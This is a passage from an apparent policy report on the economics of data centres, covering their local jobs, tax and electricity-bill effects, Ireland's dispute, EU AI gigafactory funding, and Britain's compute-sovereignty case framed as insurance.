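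Data centres also cluster. About half of Bahar and Wright's 93 counties went on to host more than one large site, so these studies measure the effect of a county's entry into the industry, which can include later sites as well as the first. Four sites with 125 staff each would employ 500 people, and if each of those jobs created another 2.5, the total would be 1,750. A county that expects only one site should plan for far fewer.

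But clustering doesn't fit all the evidence. In the first version of Bahar and Wright's paper, total employment rose by 5.8% in counties with a single large data centre and by 2.5% in counties with several. Counties with several may be larger, so the same number of new jobs would be a smaller percentage of total employment. This pattern is also what one would expect if much of the growth had nothing to do with the data centres.

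The biggest reason is probably selection, meaning that data centres tend to go to counties that were already growing faster. Between 2003 and 2007, before their data centres arrived, the future host counties increased employment by 13.6%, compared with 7.8% elsewhere. A simple regression gave an estimated 15% rise in employment from data centres. Matching counties on their earlier growth cut this to about 4%, and comparing them with places where projects were cancelled left only 100 to 200 jobs in two industries. The estimate shrank each time the comparison improved, and Yue and Zeng's figure could well shrink too. A county that resembled its neighbours in the past can still have better prospects, and a developer may know about them.

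Wright has also used satellite images of the night sky to look for wider economic growth, since a busier economy gives off more light. He told Straight Arrow that a new data centre shows up as a bright dot that "doesn't spread".

In the revised results, telecoms jobs grew around hyperscale sites but not around colocation sites, which rent space to customers who may have no staff nearby. Bahar and Wright estimate that state incentives equal about 2% of construction spending in hyperscale counties and 62% in colocation counties. The colocation figure is rough because it depends on how they divided each state's total among its counties. If it is even close, incentives probably have more influence over colocation projects, which bring fewer jobs, than over hyperscale ones.

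### Property tax

For many places, tax revenue is a better reason than jobs to want a data centre. The building and servers may be worth billions of dollars, while the site adds no children to local schools and few cars to the roads. If a data centre pays $20 million a year in property tax, the county can employ 200 teachers and police officers at $100,000 each, more than the data centre employs.

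Loudoun County, at the heart of Virginia's cluster, gets nearly half its property tax revenue from data centres. Straight Arrow reports that the county has cut residential property taxes by 38% since 2010, and that the owner of a median-priced home now saves more than $3,000 a year. In Richland Parish, Louisiana, taxes from a Meta project allowed the school system to pay teachers bonuses of up to $50,000.

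Not every host can expect Loudoun's results, because Loudoun has an unusual number of data centres. Many counties also offer to waive property tax to attract their first data centre, and may give up most of what they would have gained.

Relying on one industry is also risky. Suppose a county collects $1 billion in property tax, half of it from data centres. If the taxable value of the data centres falls by 20%, the county loses $100 million. To replace it, homeowners and other businesses would have to pay $600 million instead of $500 million, an increase of 20%. Land and buildings hold their value fairly well, but servers lose theirs within a few years. The county therefore depends on companies continuing to buy new ones, and a slump in AI spending would affect every site at once.

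It is safer to put part of the money into reserves or one-off projects, such as school buildings, than to cut tax rates, because voters will expect the lower rates to last. The political risk remains, since a council that gets half its revenue from one industry will find it hard to refuse that industry's requests.

### Who pays for the electricity

A new data centre can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. Much of a bill pays for poles, wires and substations, whose cost hardly depends on how much power flows through them. If a utility has $100 million a year of these fixed costs and sells 1 million megawatt-hours, it must recover $100 on each one. If a data centre then buys another 250,000 megawatt-hours and the fixed costs stay the same, that charge falls to $80 when spread evenly across all sales. It rises above $100 if the equipment needed to serve the data centre adds more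 than $25 million a year to the fixed costs.

| Extra network cost each year | Total fixed cost | Cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $110 million | $88 |
| $25 million | $125 million | $100 |
| $50 million | $150 million | $120 |

Bills fall if the grid has room to spare and rise if the data centre needs expensive new lines. The table is based on everyone paying the same rate, but regulators often set a lower rate per unit for large users, so households can pay more even when the average cost falls. Regulators can instead require the data centre to pay for its own lines, with a minimum payment in case it uses less power than it requested or leaves early.

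Data centres can also raise the price of the power itself. In PJM, the grid region that serves 65 million people in 13 states, the annual cost of securing enough power supply rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year. Data centres accounted for nearly two thirds of the increase, according to Bahar and Wright. That is about $8 billion, or $125 for each person in the region, though some of it reaches people through the prices that businesses charge. The rise was so steep because PJM sets the price by auction and pays it to old power stations as well as new ones, so a fairly small shortage raises the payment to nearly all of them.

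Studies of past electricity prices disagree about whether data centres raise them. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) compares American states and finds that doubling data centre capacity lowers household electricity prices by 3.5%, for a given level of household demand. The effect takes time to appear, which fits the idea that utilities gradually spread their fixed costs over more sales. Yue and Zeng found a rise of about 5%, but they could measure it only where a utility's territory was small enough to isolate the effect of one county's data centre. They consider this result less certain than their others.

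Alvarez and colleagues also found higher electricity prices. The first version of their study gives the increase as 0.009, probably in dollars per kilowatt-hour, which would be 0.9 cents, or around 8% of the 2020 price. Such a figure would normally mean 0.9%, but on that reading the average price rose by only 3.8% in 25 years, when American electricity prices rose by about half. The increase almost disappears when they compare counties within the same state. In the revised version, the effect on prices appears only in later years.

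The grid may have had spare capacity in the past and have much less now, which would help explain why these results differ. The study that found falling prices covers data centres built up to 2024, and customers in PJM began paying the higher supply costs in 2025. Past savings are therefore a poor guide to how the next large data centre will affect bills in a region already short of power.

Data centres may raise electricity bills for people who don't share in the gains. A household with a $1,800 annual electricity bill would pay another $90 if prices rose by 5%. A Loudoun homeowner who saves $3,000 in property tax would still be much better off. But Loudoun is part of the PJM grid, and a family in Pennsylvania shares the region's supply costs without getting any of Loudoun's tax revenue. A county can therefore gain from a data centre that leaves the region as a whole worse off, which is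 one reason to decide who pays for power at the state or grid level.

### The dispute in Ireland

Ireland is the best national test of these arguments because data centres use such a large share of its electricity. KPMG's *The value of data centres to Ireland* (2026), commissioned by the government, uses an input-output model to estimate that building and running data centres supported 19,472 jobs in 2024. More than half came from construction, including jobs at suppliers and jobs supported by workers' spending. Of the 8,316 jobs from running the data centres, only 39%, or about 3,200, were in the data centres themselves.

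KPMG's most quoted figure is far larger. It estimates that data centres "underpin" 876,000 jobs, 32% of national employment, in the six sectors that depend on them most. This shows that much of the economy uses computers. But a bank also depends on electricity, water and roads, and counting every firm's jobs once for each thing it depends on would soon give a total larger than the country's population. The figure doesn't measure how many jobs Ireland would lose if it had fewer data centres, since many firms could use servers in another country.

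KPMG acknowledges that its report is not a cost-benefit analysis and that it examined the costs more narrowly than the benefits. Mullally (2026) points out in *Over 870000 jobs created by data centres* that when KPMG compared Ireland's electricity use with that of other countries, it combined data centres with all other non-residential users. KPMG found that this group takes 73% of Ireland's electricity, close to Germany's 71%, but the comparison hides how much of each country's share goes to data centres.

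*How we all pay for Big Tech* (Fearon, Bresnihan and Brodie, 2026), a September working paper from Maynooth University, calls KPMG's method flawed because it links data centres to economic activity that existed long before the data centres did. The paper counts about 3,300 direct permanent jobs, close to KPMG's own figure, in an industry that used 23% of the country's electricity in 2025. By the paper's figures, the German car industry employs about 400,000 people and uses about 3% of Germany's electricity.

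Their criticism of the 876,000 is convincing, but some of their own comparisons are no better than the figure they criticise. They calculate that the health service provides 17,500 jobs for each 1% of national electricity and data centres only 144. Hospitals need nurses whether or not Ireland has data centres, so closing a data centre would not create nursing jobs. Counting jobs per unit of electricity also ignores what the electricity produces, so it favours hand looms over textile mills.

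Fearon and colleagues also estimate that the capital invested in data centres between 2019 and 2024 could have built nearly 50,000 homes. Most of that capital came from foreign technology companies, which would hardly have spent it on Irish housing. But many of the builders and electricians who worked on data centres could have built homes instead, and Ireland is short of both homes and people to build them. KPMG's job figures leave out displacement, while the housing estimate treats it as total. The actual displacement must lie somewhere between, and is probably closer to the housing estimate for construction workers than for capital.

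The effect of data centres on household bills is also disputed. Friends of the Earth Ireland's *The cost of data centre growth in Ireland* estimates that they have cost households €715 million. According to CUSP's *The Cost of Data Centres*, the estimate uses hourly data from 2015 to 2023 and comes to about €360 per household, or €40 a year. The argument is that data centres raise the wholesale price of electricity, which is set each hour by the most expensive power station needed. If wind and imports could meet demand at €60 a megawatt-hour, but data centres make it necessary to run a gas plant at €120, everyone's power costs €120.

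Data centres do add to household power costs, but how much depends on what else would have been different without them. KPMG says their long-term contracts help to finance wind and solar farms. If some of those farms would not otherwise exist, the true cost to households is lower than the estimate. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the network, because it covers only wholesale power. According to the Irish Examiner's *Data centres 'help secure 94k Irish jobs'*, Friends of the Earth expects another €1.43 billion in household costs by 2034. It wants a moratorium on new data centres, as do Fearon and colleagues. Lynch (2026), in *Do data centres pay their own way?*, is certain that data centres impose very large costs on the power system, but finds it much harder to say whether they pay enough to cover those costs.

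The government's best argument for data centres concerns the technology companies that run them. Foreign firms sold €262 billion of computer services from Ireland in 2024, more than half the country's services exports. KPMG argues that companies with both a European headquarters and data centres in Ireland are less likely to leave. If that is true, the data centres could be worth far more than the jobs they provide. But some of those exports come from assets that companies hold in Ireland for tax reasons, with little real activity there. Many companies also had other reasons to come. Lynch's article describes the link between data centres and the technology sector, "if any", as an obvious issue that people avoid discussing.

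Better evidence could settle part of this. The Irish Times' *We need more data on data centres, not spin* (2026) argues that the lack of figures leaves the debate open to spin from both sides. The government could start by asking what happened to companies that wanted a data centre in Dublin but could not get a grid connection. If they kept hiring in their Irish offices and put the servers elsewhere, Ireland can have the office jobs without supplying the electricity. If they moved the office jobs too, the case for connecting more data centres is much stronger than it appears from the 3,300 people who work in them.

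## Publicly funded computing capacity

A government that attracts a private data centre has little say over who uses it. If ministers want computing power for university scientists, hospitals or start-ups, they can buy machines or pay a company for time on its machines. The public then gets computing power for its money even if the supplier would have built the data centre anyway, which isn't true of a tax exemption. But the purchase is only worthwhile if people do useful work on the machines before newer ones outperform them.

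### The case for buying compute

The case for publicly funded computing is strongest for research. Suppose a university team needs 1,000 AI processors for 30 days to train a model. At €2 per processor per hour, the computing costs €1.44 million, more than many research grants. If the team publishes the model, companies and other scientists can use it for free. Because the university gets only part of the benefit, it will train too few models without public help.

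The case for helping small firms is weaker because a start-up can rent a single processor for a few hours. Public support makes sense mainly where investors can't judge a promising idea or where other firms will learn from the result.

Governments also argue that private lenders avoid the largest projects. A developer may need billions of euros before the first customer pays. Lenders want signed contracts, but customers don't want to sign until they know the data centre will be built. A government can help solve this problem by promising to buy some of the computing time. However, lenders may also refuse because they expect too few customers, and then taxpayers take on a risk that lenders had good reason to avoid.

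### From the purchase to a result

Public computing can fail at any of five stages, and each needs its own measure.

| Stage | What can go wrong | Useful measure |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | The state pays too much, or the chips are old by the time they arrive | Price for a given amount of computing at delivery |
| Installation | The building or the power supply is late | Date when users start real work |
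| Allocation | Time goes to people who would have rented it anyway | Share of users who would have gone without |
| Use | Processors stand idle | Hours used as a share of hours available |
| Results | The work leads to nothing useful | Difference between users and similar applicants who were turned down |

Most of the achievements governments announce are in the first two stages. The EU counts 19 public computing centres, which it calls AI Factories, and 13 smaller "antennas" linked to them. They offer free support to start-ups and other small firms, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). EuroHPC JU, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, buys supercomputers for the EU and participating countries.

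These 19 are at very different stages. The Dutch one was still looking for a supplier for its machine in March and April 2026 (EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation & hardware and software maintenance of "NLAIF" AI-optimised supercomputer* (2026)). In Germany, JUPITER is already running and ranks fifth in the world, while a second machine of its class, Alice Recoque in France, should arrive in 2027 (EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026)). The ranking is based on how fast a machine solves a standard set of equations, so a supercomputer could keep its place while doing very little useful work.

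Even a busy machine may be doing work of little value, because researchers who get free hours have no reason to economise. A scientist will run an experiment worth €500 to them even if it uses €2,000 of computing. Expert panels can reject some of these experiments when they award computing time, and a small charge would discourage more of them.

Results are harder to measure, but governments already have most of the data they need. If a panel scores applications out of 100 and gives computing time to those with 70 or more, applicants who scored 70 to 74 should be very similar to those who scored 65 to 69. Officials could compare the two groups' publications, products and revenue three years later. They could also ask how many rejected applicants rented computing elsewhere, which would give a rough but-for share.

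### Seven gigafactories

On 30 July 2026, EuroHPC JU invited companies to bid to build up to seven AI gigafactories. Its *Tender Specifications* (2026) set the gigafactories' minimum size in terms of Nvidia's H100 processor, which came out in 2022. The H100 is only a unit of measurement, and bidders are expected to install the newest chips available.

| | Each of four medium sites | Each of three large sites |
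|---|---|---|
| First phase, in H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| After expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for the expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The usual headline figure for the EU's AI gigafactories programme is €30 billion, though far less than that is certain. The total includes up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion from private investors, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026).

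| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU, first phase | €1 billion | Committed in the current budget |
| Participating states, first phase | At least €1 billion | Required, but some states had not finished budgeting for it in November 2026 |
| EU, expansion | Up to €4 billion | Depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034 |
| Participating states, expansion | At least as much as the EU | Indicative |
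| Private investors | About €20 billion | Expected |

Most of the planned computing power depends on the uncertain funding. Together, the seven sites would have at least 220,000 H100 equivalents in the first phase and 600,000 after the expansion. JUPITER has about 24,000, so the committed money would help pay for four sites of roughly its size and three about two thirds larger. Quartz (2026) reports that the European Commission says the gigafactories and AI Factories together will more than double the EU's AI computing capacity.

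The EU's payments to a site also can't exceed 17% of the cost of its computing equipment. To get the full €1 billion, a large gigafactory would have to install €5.9 billion of equipment. Officials estimate that a gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion in total, so unless the large sites cost much more than that, the EU will pay less than its maximum.

The private total is misleading in a different way, because the public money does not pay for construction. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the law allowed the EU to contribute directly to the cost of the equipment, but the EU chose to buy computing time instead. Companies therefore have to raise the whole cost of building, at least €28 billion to €35 billion for seven sites, and earn some of it back from governments later.

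This arrangement protects taxpayers if construction is late. A company has up to 18 months from signing the contract to get its site ready, and governments pay nothing until the site passes an inspection. They then pay for computing time over five years at prices agreed in advance. At the medium sites, half of the computing time will initially go to processors and tools for developers, and half to ready-made AI services, which suit public bodies and small firms without AI specialists.

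### Delays since the call

An earlier consultation, which did not require companies to commit themselves, closed in June 2025 with 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations*. By the time the formal call opened, 18 EU member states had signed the joint purchasing agreement, Agence Europe reports.

The original deadline for bids to the EU's AI gigafactory scheme was 12 November 2026. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the EU had moved it to 3 December after receiving no bids. The lack of bids is weak evidence that companies had lost interest, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and firms rarely submit such large bids early.

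The second delay came on 5 November, when the deadline for the medium sites moved to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their national budget procedures and commit their share (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). For these sites, at least, governments were holding up the programme. The deadline for the large sites stayed at 3 December.

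Spain and Portugal show how far national commitments may fall short. They have promised €200 million for the first phase, and Spain has promised another €50 million for the second, according to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). The €200 million is exactly what a large site requires from its host countries, but the €50 million is a sixteenth of what they would need to match the EU's maximum for the expansion.

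In November, Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton formed a group to bid for a gigafactory spread across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, but they had not yet chosen the Swedish site (Stan (2026), *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). The EU originally hoped to have the gigafactories running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). Bids for the medium sites are due 12 weeks later than planned, so those sites will probably open in late 2028 at the earliest.

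### Who will use the rest of the capacity

Governments will probably buy only a small part of what the gigafactories can produce. A large site would receive at least €400 million of public money for its first phase, or €80 million a year. Assuming an hour on one H100 equivalent costs €2.50, €80 million would buy 32 million hours, enough to run about 3,650 processors all year, or 9% of the 40,000. Ready-made AI services cost more per hour, so the share could be lower.

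The owners have to find customers for the other 90% or so. Bidders must show that they already have some customers, for example with letters of intent or signed contracts, but these need not be European. The rules allow large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google to be major customers and to resell the capacity to their own users. Open Future sees a contradiction in this, because the EU wants the gigafactories to reduce its dependence on these companies.

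Open Future's other objection is more serious because it applies whoever the customers are. By paying for huge sites in advance, the EU is betting that European researchers and companies will need computing on this scale. Many may need only to adapt or run an existing model, which they can do on much smaller machines. The EU requires bidders to plan for a wider range of European customers over time, but this doesn't ensure that there will be enough demand.

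In a 2024 audit of the EU's AI policy, the European Court of Auditors found that the Commission had increased its own spending on AI research without attracting much more private investment. The gigafactory contracts may attract more, because lenders value a guaranteed sale more than a research grant. If no company can finance a site, governments never start paying for it, so a failure of this kind would cost taxpayers little.

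In *Europe's AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure*, Kapoor (2026) accepts that Europe needs more computing capacity but worries that companies will keep most of the value while the public carries much of the risk. Kapoor wants publicly funded computing to be open to researchers and smaller firms. The guaranteed public share could provide that access, but only if governments have people ready to use it when the sites open. Otherwise, governments will pay for five years of computing time that nobody needs.

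### What idle processors cost

AI processors lose value quickly because each new generation does more work for the same money and electricity, so owners typically replace them after three to five years.

If a public machine with 10,000 processors costs €300 million and lasts five years, the cost spread evenly is €60 million a year, so leaving it idle for three months wastes €15 million. The loss is larger if the machine is idle when new. If the value of an hour's computing falls by 30% a year, the processors are worth about a third as much after three years. Dividing the €300 million in proportion to that value assigns much more of the cost to the early quarters than to the later ones.

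| When the machine stands idle | Cost spread evenly | Cost in line with falling value |
|---|---|---|
| First three months | €15 million | €31 million |
| Last three months | €15 million | €6 million |

An owner therefore loses about five times as much from starting late as from shutting down early. Leaving the machine off saves some electricity, but that saving is small compared with the total cost. A government should have the building, the power supply and the first users ready before it orders the chips.

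Low use throughout the machine's life can be as expensive as a late opening, and is harder to notice. If power, staff and maintenance cost another €30 million a year, the machine costs €450 million over five years. It could provide 438 million processor-hours in that time.

| Share of hours used | Cost of each hour used |
|---|---|
| 100% | €1.03 |
| 80% | €1.28 |
| 60% | €1.71 |
| 40% | €2.57 |

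### Owning or renting

Critics of publicly owned computers argue that governments should rent from commercial clouds instead. Cloud companies buy chips in bulk and share them among many customers, so when one customer leaves chips idle, another can use them. They also bear the loss when a chip goes out of date.

Whether renting is cheaper depends on how busy the public machine would be and how fast rental prices fall. If renting costs €2 an hour for all five years, the machine above is cheaper if it is in use more than 51% of the time. If the rental price starts at €2 and falls by 15% a year, it averages €1.48, and the threshold rises to 69%. If it falls by 30% a year, the average is €1.11 and the threshold is 93%. A university computing centre with a long queue might manage 80%, but few could sustain 93% for five years.

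Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers free time on national machines. The largest, Isambard-AI, cost about £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia processors. In India, private companies instead supply the processors, and the government pays up to 40% of an eligible user's bill under the IndiaAI Mission.

If nobody uses a processor, the British taxpayer loses money, whereas in India the supplier does. Indian users also pay 60% of the price themselves, so they have a reason not to waste computing time. But a poor university may not be able to afford that share, and some of the subsidy will go to companies that would have paid full price. If only a quarter of the subsidised hours are additional, the government spends 160% of the full price on each extra hour of computing. Giving away only those extra hours would be cheaper, if officials could tell who needed them.

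To compare the two schemes properly, an evaluator would need to know how many hours of computing people used, what the government paid per hour and how many of those users would otherwise have gone without. The number of processors is not enough, because it measures capacity rather than use. Britain's goal of expanding its sovereign compute twentyfold by 2030 is also a target for capacity, so ministers could meet it even if half of that capacity went unused.

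Supporters of public ownership reply that price isn't the only consideration. When chips are scarce, a cloud company may serve its biggest customers first or raise its prices, while a government with its own machine can decide which work goes first. That may matter to a health service or in a national emergency. Ownership also gives a government some bargaining power, because it can refuse a bad offer from a cloud company and do at least part of the work itself.

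Both points are reasonable, but they support owning only enough capacity for essential and steady work. Suppose public users need 6,000 processors for ten months of the year and 10,000 for the other two. If the government owns 10,000 processors, 4,000 stand idle for ten months. It could instead own 6,000 and rent the rest when needed. Bargaining power also depends on being able to move work from one system to another, which takes skilled staff and software that runs on both. The EU wants each gigafactory to have European-controlled software within four years of opening, using open-source programs where possible, partly to make switching suppliers easier.

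The gigafactory contracts fall between owning and renting, and have some of the drawbacks of each. Governments get a guaranteed amount of computing time, but operators only have to make a "best-efforts" attempt to provide a large block of processors at once, for example to train a big model. Governments also lock in the price of each type of chip for the whole contract. If market prices fell by 30% a year, a price that was fair at the start would be about four times the market rate by the fifth year. The EU expects big discounts in return for its commitment, and for the expansion, operators can't charge more for the same amount of computing than they originally offered, but neither protects governments from a fall that steep.

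A fixed price also makes the contract valuable to lenders, so the EU can't remove the risk of overpaying without making the sites harder to finance. It could share that risk with operators by fixing the price for the first two years and then tying it partly to market rates. Operators would probably ask for a higher starting price, but governments would be much less likely to pay several times the market rate for old chips in 2032.

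## The arguments from national independence and international competition

A subsidised data centre could lose public money and still be worth having if it kept hospitals running after a foreign supplier cut them off, or kept the country competitive where falling behind would do serious harm. Ministers can use such arguments to defend almost any loss, so both need careful tests. Spending on independence works like insurance, and the protection has to be worth its price. Competition justifies a subsidy only if public money can change who wins and winning is worth the cost.

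### The premises of the independence argument

The case for paying to have data centres at home rests on four claims:

- A foreign government or company may cut off the country's supply of AI computing.
- The loss would be severe.
- Data centres at home would prevent it.
- No cheaper protection would work as well.

Governments have restricted access to computing before, even for allies. In the 1960s the United States refused to let France buy supercomputers for its nuclear programme. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries could import, including EU members such as Poland and Portugal but not Britain. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. That July, Microsoft suspended an Indian oil refiner's email and other services after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner, and restored them about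 a week later.

The United States still seems very unlikely to cut Britain off completely. A shortage in which American companies serve their home customers first seems more plausible, as does a threat to restrict supply during a trade dispute. HM Treasury argues in its Data Centre Covenant that domestic capacity would give Britain more options if global supply tightened.

How much a country would lose if its access to AI were cut off depends on what it uses AI for. Most offices could manage without it for a week, since their staff use it for only an hour or two, but a hospital that relied on AI to read its scans could not. DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2025) also mentions driverless cars and high-frequency trading, which need answers too quickly to wait for a distant server. This dependence is growing, so the claim that a cut-off would be severe is likely to become stronger.

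### Britain's 6 gigawatts

HM Treasury stated in an October 2026 covenant that protecting the national interest "will require 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030". It described that interest as staying "in the conversation internationally" and having secure access to AI models locally. The covenant gives no calculation for the 6 GW figure.

DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) gave the same number as a forecast of the AI-capable capacity the country would need. The forecast probably comes from modelling that the consultancy McKinsey did for DSIT. In McKinsey's middle scenario, British demand for computing grows from 1.8 gigawatts in 2024 to 6.3 gigawatts in 2030.

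If that is the source, the government has published McKinsey's estimate of how much computing firms, consumers and public bodies are likely to want. McKinsey did not work out how much of this Britain must have at home to be safe. The estimate therefore does not show what the national interest requires, just as the amount of food the British expect to eat does not show how much the country has to grow.

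The details of the modelling make the national-interest claim look weaker still:

- The 6.3 gigawatts include ordinary computing, such as websites and databases. DSIT's growth rates imply about 1.8 gigawatts of that in 2030, which leaves 4.5 for AI. (McKinsey counted only the power that reaches the computers. Adding up to 30% for cooling and other overheads brings 4.5 to about 5.9, so the government may have reached 6 that way instead.)
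- Public bodies, including the health service and defence, account for only 0.2 gigawatts, or about 3% of the total.
- DSIT calls the analysis preliminary and not an agreed government forecast. It also concludes that the current supply of data centres "meets sovereign demand".

DSIT warns of a gap of up to 5 gigawatts between supply and demand by 2030. This figure is based on the highest forecast of demand, 8.5 gigawatts, and a supply of only 3.3 gigawatts. McKinsey itself expects a gap of 3 gigawatts.

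Other forecasts of supply are higher. NESO, which runs the grid, told Parliament it expected 5.2 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in 2030, within a range of 3.7 to 6.3. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* puts the country on course for 4.9 gigawatts. However, *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom* (Alexander, 2026) found that much of today's capacity is unused.

Two parliamentary committees could now ask for the missing calculation. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee has opened an inquiry into whether Britain can build enough computing capacity (Business Quarter, *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity*, 2026). A new Commons committee is examining the draft planning policy for data centres and asked for evidence on 4 December (UK Parliament, *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence*, 2026).

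### Who controls a data centre on national soil

Even if Britain had its 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity, foreign governments and companies could still stop much of it from working. *Sovereign AI* (2025) argues that real independence would require control of the chip factories, the software and the behaviour of the models, as well as the data centres.

| What a data centre needs | Who usually controls it | What could happen in a cut-off |
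|---|---|---|
| Chips | American designers, who rely mainly on factories in Taiwan | Installed chips keep working, but the owner can't replace or add to them |
| An operating company | Often an American cloud company | The company could lock customers out within hours |
| Software | Chip designers and cloud companies | Programs may run without updates, unless they need permission from a server abroad |
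| AI models | A few developers, mostly American or Chinese | A developer can withdraw a model it keeps private, but not one that users have already downloaded |

An export ban on chips would do its damage gradually, over the three to five years that installed processors typically last, while an order to the company operating a data centre could take effect the same day. Domestic data centres therefore give some protection against a chip ban, but much less against an order to their operator.

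Foreign companies often operate a country's data centres. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment. Among projects with AI uses, the American share of investment was 56%. Domestic companies operated 11% of the total by value.

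These figures are rough because the data stop in the third quarter of 2024 and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment. Excluding that part would raise the American share to 75%, but the unidentified operators may well include many local firms, so the true share could be much closer to 48%.

The large British projects follow the same pattern. Macfarlanes' *Data centres at the intersection of sovereignty and innovation* lists commitments from Google, Microsoft, Blackstone, CoreWeave and BlackRock, all of them American. DSIT acknowledges that foreign companies' data centres in Britain could still expose sensitive information to outsiders. Its examples of sovereign compute are publicly owned supercomputers and capacity that the government rents in British data centres. Most of the 6 gigawatts would be neither publicly owned supercomputers nor capacity rented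 by the government.

(The EU's gigafactories have a similar weakness, because their chips will be American, as Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, points out.)

Few governments want complete self-sufficiency. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a range from full domestic control to "managed interdependence" with foreign providers. DSIT wants Britain to be able to act independently "where it matters most", and the UK Government accepts that allies will handle some of the country's AI work. This aim is sensible but hard to reconcile with a target roughly equal to the country's entire expected use.

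### What location still gives the host

Supporters of domestic data centres can reply that location matters even when foreigners own everything inside the building. A British judge can do very little if an American company stops serving the NHS from Virginia. If the servers are in Slough, the judge can order the company's local staff to keep them running, and the government can threaten to seize the servers. Servers worth billions of pounds are hard to move, so the owner would lose a lot by abandoning them, which gives the host country bargaining power before any dispute reaches a court.

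International law recognises this power over activity within a country's borders. It also lets a country claim authority over its own companies wherever they operate. Richardson and colleagues recommend that the US government use this authority over American companies to regulate computing already installed abroad, which export controls can no longer stop. An American company in Slough could therefore receive contradictory orders from the British and American governments, and would probably obey whichever government could do it more harm.

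The host country doesn't always win such a contest. EU law forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Iran, but many left Iran anyway in 2018 because they valued the American market more. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from the Chinese plants that finish most of the company's chips, and carmakers ran short. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. Nexperia's location gave the government legal power over the company, but not over its operations in China.

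Contracts can't fully solve this either, because a company can't promise to ignore its own country's laws. BCLP's *If you build it, will they come?* (2026) describes an EU proposal to address the problem. To gain certain assurance levels, non-EU cloud companies would have to ensure that no national law could compel them to degrade or disrupt their service.

A host country has the most power over physical things on its territory, such as chips and electricity, and the least over anything delivered through a network. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) defines independence as the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and carry them out locally. A government that wants this needs trusted local staff who hold the access keys, software that runs without contacting its maker, and stored copies of downloadable models. These cost far less than a gigawatt of data centres, and without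 them the data centres may be of little use in a crisis.

### What the insurance is worth

The yearly premium worth paying for protection is:

premium = probability of a cut-off in a year × loss that the protection would avoid

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that Britain loses access to foreign AI. Without domestic data centres, losing access would cost £50 billion. With them it would still cost £40 billion, because many of them would depend on foreign operators and models. The data centres would therefore avoid a loss of £10 billion, which makes them worth a premium of £100 million a year. Multiplying the probability by the whole £50 billion would give £500 million, overstating the premium fivefold.

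£100 million is only a little more than the £80 million a year that DSIT expects the electricity discount to save one 500-megawatt site in Scotland.

Some of the capacity is also worth far more than the rest. The table below divides the £10 billion among the uses that 6 gigawatts might protect. The losses are invented, but the first row uses McKinsey's figure for public sector demand.

| Use | Capacity | Loss avoided | Yearly premium at a 1% risk | Premium per gigawatt |
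|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public services and defence | 0.2 GW | £5 billion | £50 million | £250 million |
| Banks, energy and telecoms | 0.8 GW | £3 billion | £30 million | £38 million |
| Everything else | 5 GW | £2 billion | £20 million | £4 million |

Nobody knows the real probability. If it were 5%, every premium would be five times as high, but public services would still be worth protecting first.

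If Britain would reach 4.9 gigawatts anyway, as Computer Weekly expects, a subsidy that brings the total to 6 gigawatts adds only 1.1. In a crisis, the government could reserve the existing capacity for essential uses, so the extra capacity would mostly protect the uses in the bottom row.

Governments have good reasons to pay somewhat more than the formula allows. Homeowners pay more for fire insurance than their average loss because they can afford the premium but could not afford to lose the house. A government may reasonably pay extra to protect its health service for the same reason. Domestic capacity could also make a cut-off less likely, since there is little point in threatening one that would do little damage.

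Even so, a government should compare the price with that of other kinds of protection. Britain already has about 2 gigawatts of data centres, ten times what its public sector may need in 2030. The government could pay owners for the right to take over some of this capacity in an emergency, much as Britain pays power stations to be available in winter. Those buildings would need enough AI chips, which the government could require as part of the deal. Contracts with suppliers in several countries would help if only one of them cut Britain off, though not in a worldwide shortage.

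Governments that want much more capacity at home don't have to subsidise it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* calls for planning and energy reforms, arguing that private companies cannot invest fast enough without them. Removing unnecessary delays would reduce the cost of building data centres without any public payments to their owners.

### The race as governments describe it

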